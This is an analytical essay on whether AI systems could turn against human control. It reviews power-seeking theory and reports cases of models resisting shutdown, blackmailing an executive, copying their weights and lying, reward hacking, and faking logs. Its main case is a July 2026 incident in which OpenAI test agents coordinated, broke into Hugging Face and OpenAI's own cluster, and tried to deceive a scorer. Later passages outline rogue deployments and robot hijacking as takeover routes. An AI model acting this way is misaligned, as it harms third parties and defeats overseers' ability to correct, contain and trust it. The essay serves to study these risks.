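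In a simple thought experiment, a robot stands in a hallway with an off switch and a door. If it presses the switch, it stays off for good. Behind the door are three rooms, and it can settle permanently in any one of them. If the robot cares about its average reward over the very long run, its time in the hallway hardly counts, and it chooses whichever of the four end states (off or one of the three rooms) has the highest reward. An observer who knows nothing about the robot's goal might assume that each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. On that assumption, the robot would avoid switching off in three cases out of four. With 999 rooms, it would do so in 999 cases out of 1,000.

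Turner and colleagues take any set of scores and count what happens when they assign the same scores to the states in every possible order, so they do not need to assume that every end state is equally likely to be the favourite. If the off state scores 4 and the three rooms score 3, 2 and 1, the robot switches itself off. But there are 24 ways to assign those four scores, and the off state gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, the robot goes through the door. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour staying on, they mean a majority of such rearrangements.

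"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each end state gets a random score between 0 and 1. A robot that is already off has only one end state, so its average score is 0.5. A robot that is still on and can reach three end states can pick the best of them, which averages 0.75. Staying on therefore gives the robot more power in this sense, even if it doesn't dominate anyone.

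The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies immediately by going left but can reach thousands of other end states by going another way. Most reward functions favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's real scoring.

The result depends on the robot caring about the distant future. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare the off state with the space just behind the door and prefer each half the time. The theorem also covers only perfectly optimal agents in finite models, and trained systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed this restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which showed that similar tendencies appear in a wide range of decision-makers whose choices can be redirected toward different outcomes, including any that choose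 based on expected utility.

More important for the revolt argument, avoiding an off switch is very different from ruling people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. They also point out that designers try to choose good goals, whereas the theorem treats every rearrangement of the scores alike.

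### Thorstad's three claims

David Thorstad's criticism centres on that gap. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate.

The weakest claim, which he calls Goal Realization, is that there are several things an agent could have that would increase its chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity and amount to an existential catastrophe.

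Bostrom's definition starts from Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and infers Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents are likely to seek those things. Thorstad thinks this inference fails because agents usually have more than one goal. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

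The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to justify. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, so in a small way he pursues money. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing, as well as unrealistic. To predict a takeover from instrumental convergence, one would have to show that AI systems will care so little about the consequences that they would be willing to disempower everyone to gain power.

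A machine would have to be badly misaligned to have a motive to take power. Placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, to use Thorstad's example, would not be enough. He describes two ways in which a system could be misaligned badly enough. It might treat human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or it might value some other goal so much that achieving more of it outweighs any harm. If a machine counts humans losing control of the world as minus 1,000 and each paperclip as plus 1, then 1,001 extra paperclips would outweigh that loss.

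Turner and colleagues' theorem shows that many agents would avoid shutdown, but Thorstad says this belongs at a later stage of the argument. A system intent on taking power would resist being turned off, but so might one with no such aim. (The same difficulty applies to Warwick's machines with a "will to survive".) Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even close off options, for example by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with.

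Thorstad also questions how the argument counts states. Suppose the designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a sealed network of states in which the agent can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten rooms and three remain behind the door, then by the same reasoning as before, the robot's favourite will be in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13, or about 77% of the time, so most agents would now shut themselves away. Either the danger has an implausibly easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the ten rooms are much the same and treat them as one. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but he points out that it abandons the counting that produced the original result.

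A defender of the theorem could say that the count should include only differences an agent might care about, and that the outside world offers far more of those than any sealed dream. This seems right, but then nobody can do the count without knowing something about the agent's goals. The theorem was appealing because it seemed to work without such knowledge.

Thorstad's last objection is the most damaging. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at minus 100. He would rob her if those values were swapped, but that doesn't mean he was ever close to doing so. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. In the hallway example, 18 of the 24 rearrangements keep the robot running, but that proportion would predict its behaviour only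 if training assigned values at random, which training is meant to avoid.

### How much the thesis still predicts

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney accepts part of this criticism and tries to defend the rest of the argument. He proposes that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, with a wider range of probabilities. He proves that if one option keeps open everything another does and adds more, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the first option as the second. Free information is a simple example, because an agent can always ignore what it learns, so learning it cannot leave the agent worse off.

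Real choices usually give an agent some options while removing others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do, even with only three possible outcomes. Suppose one option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two at 50% each. A second option lets it raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving the other two at 20% each. An agent that would be happy with two of the three outcomes should take the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of success instead of 80%. An agent that would be happy with only one should take the second, which gives it 60% instead of 50%. Someone who doesn't know how many outcomes would satisfy the agent can't tell which option it will see as more powerful.

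Tarsney expects most agents that maximize expected utility to have a motive to seek absolute or nearly absolute power if they have a chance at it, unless they already have good prospects or would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome could bring about the one it most prefers. If AI systems face many strong rivals, and even the most powerful cannot hope for total control, he thinks the thesis that most agents would seek power may be of little use in predicting what those systems will do.

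Whether a machine would have a motive to take power depends partly on whether it could succeed. A system with no realistic chance of winning has much less reason to try, but that might change once its chances improve. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore only limited evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

Tarsney also considers systems that simply dislike seeking power. He writes that if we know nothing about an AI, it is natural to suppose that it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. But developers do not choose their systems at random. They can train them to dislike seeking power, and whether that training succeeds is an empirical question that reasoning from ignorance cannot settle.

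*The Veto Variable* defends the convergence thesis on different grounds from Turner's but accepts a similar limit. An argument that shows the direction of an incentive but not its strength is not a prediction. Gallow likewise finds that random desires would produce only a bias towards certain choices. A bias still deserves attention if the stakes are high enough. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about".

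Thorstad's standard of proof is the right one for someone who claims that a takeover is likely, but it is stricter than a case for precautions needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a wide range of agents to seek catastrophic power, whereas a single capable system could be dangerous if nothing stopped it, even if a thousand others had decent aims.

### How training could produce the wrong aims

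Developers shape most of a modern AI system's aims through training rather than writing them in line by line. A random draw of goals is therefore a poor model of how AI systems come to have aims. In training, developers let the system attempt tasks, score the results and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This process can go wrong in two well-known ways.

Developers can reward the wrong thing, and a system may then learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent in a simulated garden earned points for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head, so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and stopped watering. In another, a system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but earned points for the height of the red block's top. It learned to stand the red block on end and let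 it fall. Russell imagines a nightmare version in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person to run more trials.

A system can also learn the wrong aim when its training score rewards the right behaviour. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value collecting the keys as well. This did little harm during training, because the agent needed keys to open chests. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to cut down trees as quickly as possible where there were many, and then caused deforestation elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Developers cannot detect the problem from training scores if the intended and accidental aims lead to the same behaviour in every situation they test.

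None of these agents was dangerous. Thorstad argues that such examples rely on very simple systems. A model trained on text about nearly every subject has been exposed to far more situations, and can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave moral reasons.

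GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Thorstad calls it "far from the best model". The newer models of 2026 probably understand human values even better, which supports his argument that a superintelligent AI would not take instructions absurdly literally. But understanding a value is different from acting on it, and a fraudster may be able to explain very well why fraud is wrong. Asking a model about an obviously monstrous plan also tests only what it says in a short conversation, while most of the worry is about what an agent does halfway through a long task, when a small violation would help it finish.

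It may also be hard to notice that something has gone wrong. Researchers still find it difficult to interpret the inner workings of large models, so they judge them mainly by their behaviour. A system whose aims differ from what its developers want would have a reason to behave well while they are checking, to avoid being corrected. This is a case of instrumental convergence. The key collector would have the same reason if it were clever enough to understand its situation.

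Russell thinks designers can prevent the problem by making the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a household robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner would love a repainted kitchen, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that the owner would hate it, worth minus 10. If the robot repaints the kitchen regardless, it can expect 2 points. If it leaves its off switch working, and the owner uses the switch only to prevent the bad outcome, the robot can expect 6. The switch is worth 4 points to the robot, so the robot has a reason to protect it.

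The benefit disappears if the robot becomes certain that repainting is right, because the owner then has nothing to teach it. It also disappears if the owner presses the switch at random. That would stop half of the good projects along with half of the bad ones, leaving an expected score of 1, which is worse than ignoring the owner. Russell admits that people are irrational, inconsistent and sometimes evil, and that learning their values from their behaviour is difficult. But his proposal shows that resistance to shutdown depends on a machine's design and does not follow from intelligence alone.

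### Whether competition breeds selfish machines

Another argument is that developers could end up with selfish machines even if they know exactly what they are doing. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) revives Butler's comparison between machines and animals more carefully. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever sells.

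He imagines one firm telling its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its own not to get caught. The rival's agent may rarely do anything illegal, but having more options will sometimes help it win. Other firms then copy the rival or lose business. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off, or that make themselves essential to power grids and banks, last longer than agents that don't. If AIs come to design their successors, thousands of generations could pass before people understood what was happening.

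Hendrycks's argument does not require machines to be malicious. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a thing spread at the expense of others. He points out that lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which may account for a quarter of cub deaths, without any idea that they are spreading their genes. Similarly, he writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, even without any intent. Much ordinary automation would count as selfish by this definition, so selfishness in this sense does not imply a wish to rule.

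Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people chose which dogs to breed and often killed the aggressive ones. For Boudry and Friederich, whether selection produces selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 came from decisions by people at OpenAI about what to build and release, not from copies of GPT-4 fighting for survival in the wild. The two argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in nature.

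Developers also have commercial reasons to make machines docile. Russell writes that if one household robot cooks the family cat for dinner, the whole household robot industry will be out of business.

But a domesticated animal is only as safe as its breeder wants it to be. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could select AI systems for lethality. Hendrycks's rival firm similarly selects for AI systems that break the law discreetly. The comparison with dogs is also weak because breeding them for docility or floppy ears leaves the breeder in charge. Companies select AI systems for intelligence, which could eventually help a system get around the company's control.

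A clever enough system might work out which traits its developers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. That is a fair answer to a purely evolutionary argument, but the danger remains because goal misgeneralization could produce the first unwanted aim. That aim need not be selfish, and a system that cared only about collecting keys would have as much reason to hide its aim as a selfish system would.

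The two sides largely agree about what would happen if people lost control of how AIs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power could be a grave danger. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels describe the same possibility in a 2026 paper. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they warn that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will favour the systems best at escaping. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in much the same way.

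TechRadar also quotes Steels as saying it is "inevitable" that AI development will eventually use evolution. This prediction about what developers will do does not make a revolt inevitable, because they can use evolutionary methods inside a closed system and still decide what gets out.

Researchers still disagree about how close the danger is. Boudry thinks today's AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing affordable precautions against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry distrusts that principle, which he blames for harmful mistakes over nuclear power and vaccines, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. He adds that even uncontrolled evolution rarely ends in total victory, since parasites almost never wipe out their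 hosts. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because parasites need living hosts, while an AI that could maintain its own hardware might not need people.

### Which claims about motive stand up

The projection objection does not answer the revolt argument in general. A machine can have a reason to resist people without consciousness, hatred or an evolutionary past, as in the coffee robot example. It is well established that survival, information and resources are useful for very many goals, and that training can give a system aims its makers did not intend. Turner's theorem is mathematically sound, but it is about the number of possible goals and does not measure how often training produces them.

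It is still a conjecture that capable AI systems will develop aims strong enough, and indifferent enough to people, to make permanent control of humanity worth the effort, or that market competition will produce such aims while developers still decide which systems to copy. The motive premise needs only *some* machines to turn against human authority, which is much easier to believe than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because there are many developers and their methods remain imperfect. But most aims that would turn a machine against human authority would be too small to require taking over anything. A revolt would be inevitable only if at least one system ended up with a far more ambitious aim whatever its designers did, and Russell's uncertain robot is a reason to doubt that.

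## What AI systems have done against their operators' wishes

Most of the evidence on whether existing AI systems resist people comes from staged tests. The largest exception is an attack in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's servers against OpenAI's wishes.

A revolt would require the ability to get past people's controls, a motive for taking power, enough coordination for many systems to act together, and the persistence to continue after people try to stop them. A system can show one of these without the others. For example, cheating on a test can take great ability but doesn't require a motive for taking power.

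### The shutdown and blackmail tests of 2025

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 worked through simple maths problems until a message warned that requesting the next one would shut down the computer. The model had access to the shutdown script, and in 79 of 100 runs it disabled the script and continued with the problems. When Palisade added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs.

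The drop from 79 to 7 suggests that most of the resistance came from unclear priorities, since Palisade had told o3 to finish the problems but had not said that the shutdown came first. That explanation fits the last 7 runs less well. In those runs, o3 showed some ability to resist shutdown and a motive tied to the task, much like that of the robot that disables its off switch to fetch coffee.

In a test the same year, Anthropic put 16 models, one at a time, in charge of email at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone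 in ordinary use.

In a variant of the test, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. A model that recognizes tests may therefore look much safer than it is. It is also hard to learn much by giving newer models the same test, because the story has been public since 2025 and they may recognize it.

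Apollo Research found that several models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, would try to disable oversight or deceive their developers when strongly instructed to pursue a goal, according to *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026). In one case, Claude 3 Opus copied what it took to be its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server and then lied about it.

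The most common problem with newer models is reward hacking, or cheating to earn a better score. METR, an organization that measures how long AI systems can work on their own, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess the model's abilities. When Britain's AI Security Institute recently tested models' hacking skills, every model sometimes tried to cheat, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

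Some models have also left the computers meant to contain them. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its model Mythos had broken out of an isolated test computer and emailed a researcher about it. Anthropic had told it to try to escape, so the model showed it was able to break out but did not disobey by doing so. In May, OpenAI said that an internal model had got around its restrictions and posted test results on the public site GitHub, although its instructions were to use an internal Slack channel.

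### What "weakly plausible" means

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how much evidence 19 studies of this kind provide for eight properties that could help an AI escape control: agency, copying itself, learning the wrong goal, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception and situational awareness (a model's ability to use knowledge of itself and its circumstances).

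Three of the reviewers separately rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They then combined the ratings with the direction of the evidence. "Highly plausible" means good evidence for the property, "weakly plausible" means seriously flawed evidence for it, and "speculative" means very poor or contradictory evidence.

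Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. The evidence on copying was rated speculative because the only two studies disagreed. Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible, largely because the most rigorous study found evidence against it. Loss of control overall was also rated "weakly plausible", which describes the state of the evidence and not the probability of the danger, which could still be very high or very low.

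No study scored well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties could responsibly do so, since a fully realistic test of escape would give a model a real chance to get out. They also acknowledge choosing studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet no rating was stronger than "weakly plausible".

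The review is a fair judgement on the first generation of tests, but it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it is out of date on what AI systems can do in December 2026. It also leaves out passive loss of control.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 took place on real networks, although they began in a test. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing them and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

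OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't give the agent enough access to reach the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

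On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages on a shared server from which the agents downloaded software. Other agents found the messages and replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the server to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They also got onto the internet.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and they could have passed by submitting their answers. But they had read a paper on ExploitGym that describes a further check on how an agent obtained its flag, and they expected to fail it. They spent days preparing to get past this check by deception, though OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that this work did not improve their scores.

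The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, because they hoped to find records of other test runs that would show how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues judge this to be a stronger motive than stealing answers. On 10 July one agent found working login details for the site. Early the next day, it found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined the attack. About 700 took part in all. Some joined because the attack might help the "collective", but did not say how it would help with their own task.

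The agents divided up the work and asked one another for permission before risky steps. Some agreed to experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the others information. Many of them expected to fail anyway, so they had less to lose, and at least one agent backed out when it judged the risk to itself too high. Agents also sometimes interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

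Agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of which appeared to be small experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". But in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said that only about half a dozen agents in the 1,200 transcripts she and her colleagues searched considered alerting a human, and that none did. One wrote that there was no user to notify, although by then the agents could have sent an email.

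### How the attack ended

Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main organizers of the attack, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably shut the agents down before they had used up their computing budgets. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not know during the attack that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

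Between 13 and 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI itself and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. The next day its staff connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face, and on 21 July the company made its role public.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May, and one OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity late that month. When heavy traffic from the agents crashed the shared server on 4 July, staff repaired it and unknowingly erased an earlier message board. The leaders handling the crash had not understood what the agents were using the server for.

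OpenAI blames several weaknesses in its training and testing. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The company had also switched off some safeguards for the test. It later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could reduce the tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

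### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the attack on OpenAI's own cluster. They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts and withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

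The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. They did not catch it lying but say they might not have noticed if it had lied. They also could not question the main model, an internal research system, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

The scale of the attack is the best-supported finding because it rests on stored messages that the investigators could count and trace. The account of motives is less certain because it depends on excerpts and summaries of the agents' written reasoning, most of them produced by another AI.

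### Half way to a takeover, or cheating on a test

Cotra, writing for herself, went further than the joint report and said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was measuring from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its own work passed. In July, over a thousand agents pursued projects that lasted for days. They also acquired internet access and other resources because these might be useful later, as instrumental convergence predicts.

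Cotra expected that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, agents would be capable of setting up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of a model running inside an AI company without any human knowing. Her estimate covered only this first step, though some readers took it as a forecast of a takeover in six months. She later described the steps between a rogue deployment and a takeover, in which the hidden agents would recruit newer models while the company, and eventually governments, handed more work to AI.

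"More than 50%" describes how far behaviour has moved, not a probability. Nobody knows how hard the remaining distance would be to cover. It includes deceiving people who are actively looking for trouble, and probably keeping that up for months, which the agents in July hardly attempted. Cotra calls their lack of interest in humans one of the most comforting facts about the case, but she also thinks it was fragile. The agents got their idea of the scoring from a published paper, and if that paper had described human inspectors, they might have worked just as hard to fool humans. The guess is reasonable, but nobody can test it on the model, which OpenAI has withdrawn.

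Others thought the models were doing their assigned task, but in an unwelcome way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune in July that the models had followed the goal OpenAI set "in the cleverest way" they could think of, and that he saw no sign of scheming. Fortune published his comments a month before the investigators published their findings about faked records and about agents that joined in with no clear benefit to their own task. Those findings weaken his description, since some agents wrote that they had drifted from their assignment. They don't undermine his main point, because none of the published evidence shows an agent seeking power over people for its own sake. A November 2026 summary from Redwood Research similarly concludes that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because doing so raises their score.

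Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the word "rogue". In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering while making its products look powerful. OpenAI's account supports her criticism of the engineering. But a company can be fully to blame for an attack that none of its employees ordered, and careless containment does not explain why the agents chose Hugging Face.

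Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who takes the danger of AI takeover seriously, also warned in July against treating the attack as proof that alignment training fails. He said OpenAI might not have given some of the models any such training, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Later reports only partly settle whether it did. GPT-5.6 Sol was a public model running with some of its safeguards off. But about 95% of the agents were copies of the research model, and OpenAI has not fully explained how it trained that model.

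Although the incident is poor evidence that machines want to rule, it is good evidence that they may be able to do serious harm without wanting to. The goal of passing a test was enough to lead to a criminal break-in at a company that had nothing to do with the test.

### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

The July records cannot show whether the message board changed the agents' behaviour or merely attracted those already inclined to cheat. Vaid (2026) tested this directly in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, along with instructions not to write code just to get past that test. An honest agent could report the fault or accept failure.

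Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule were the same, so seeing the cheat made the difference.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them cheated too. A likely reason is that agents can learn how to get past the test even from a rejected cheat. Agents were much more likely to copy cheats that had been approved, and in their reasoning they often cited the approval as a justification.

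Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents cheating reached 30% after three rounds where honest agents said nothing, but stayed at 12% where they posted warnings.

The cheating did not reliably persist. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%, close to the ordinary rate. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

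One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This shows that capable agents don't necessarily copy their peers. The result may not hold for other Claude models, since other researchers have found that an earlier one copied cheats more readily than an OpenAI model did.

Vaid's experiments provide strong evidence that one agent's misconduct makes another's more likely, which is a weak form of coordination. They provide little evidence about joint planning, which the July agents did show, and none about a wish for power. They cover only one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Their main lesson is that a developer who tests agents one at a time could approve a model that cheats nearly every time in a group.

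### What a revolt would still need

By December 2026, the evidence for ability is much stronger than what Uuk and colleagues had to judge. Agents have got past the controls of a leading AI company and broken into another firm's servers. However, some safeguards were off and the defenders did not know what they were facing, which made this easier than beating an alert opponent. The agents' detailed reasoning about how OpenAI would score them also counts against the finding that models lack situational awareness, although they got an important detail of the scoring wrong.

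The evidence for persistence is mixed. At Hugging Face, the agents set up programs that restarted themselves across 11 machines, and the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. Agents built on a newer model also appear to have found the old messages and continued their predecessors' projects. So an aim can outlast the agents that started with it, although Vaid's notes passed on little of the habit. Redwood Research warns that such coordination among mostly short-sighted agents could leave a lasting foothold inside an AI company that later, more capable models could use.

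There is no public evidence that this has happened. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied ran on computers and budgets that OpenAI had given them, and most of their activity stopped when their runs ended. Those that reached OpenAI's cluster on 19 July might have been able to start copies of themselves, but their activity was so conspicuous that the company noticed it the same day. To survive a determined effort to stop them, agents would need computing power that people could not find or cut off.

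These incidents differ from a revolt most in motive. The agents of July 2026 and those in Vaid's experiments cheated to pass tests, and o3 resisted shutdown to finish its maths problems. In Anthropic's scenario, models used blackmail to avoid replacement, which is the closest of these cases to defying human authority, but they were not trying to govern anyone. An agent that cheats on tests, as those in July did, could begin to seek the kind of power a revolt requires if it found that control over its developers made cheating easier, but no agent is known to have done so.

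## Whether machines could win, and whether they would need to fight

An AI system that wanted power over people would have to get it and then keep it. Warwick assumed that it could, because he thought the most intelligent party dominates. Whitby and Oliver pointed out that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies. An engineer may understand a power station far better than the energy minister, but the minister can order it to close because the minister has a legal office, a budget and staff who carry out instructions. An AI would need substitutes for these.

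### Turning intelligence into power

Money is probably the easiest substitute to get. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, suggests in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it could not do itself. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can already break into a company's servers. The people an AI hired might never learn who was paying them, since plenty of freelancers never meet their clients. But employees ask questions, talk to each other and leave, and stolen money attracts investigators. An AI could hide its purpose by splitting a job into small pieces, though the work would then take longer.

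An AI with enough computers could also run a thousand copies of itself, all of which know the plan and work day and night, whereas a human plotter would have to find and persuade a thousand skilled accomplices. However, each copy needs chips and electricity, and somebody may notice the cost.

Robots would let those copies act in the physical world. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, counts self-driving cars, drones and household machines as robots. By that definition there are millions of robots, far more than there are US government soldiers and civil servants. If many robots share a flaw, a hostile state or an AI acting alone could use it to command them all at once. In one scenario, hijacked vehicles, drones and locomotives attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and cut them off, endangering a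 million people and disrupting a third of America's container shipping capacity.

The number of robots exaggerates the danger because most can do very little. A robot vacuum cleaner counts as a robot but could not help hold a port. The scenario also describes destruction, and robots able to wreck a port would not necessarily be able to govern a city. People would respond by disconnecting the robots. However, Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over repair work, few trained people might be left to do it, which would slow the recovery.

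### What machines need from people

AI runs on chips that eventually fail, in buildings that need electricity and cooling. People run the power stations, mine the copper and deliver the spare parts. New chips are made in some of the most complicated factories in the world, which rely on long chains of suppliers. An AI that destroyed this economy would lose the electricity and replacement chips it needs to keep running.

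In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether an AI could overcome such obstacles and kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed by using nuclear weapons, disease or deliberate overheating of the climate, not whether it would try.

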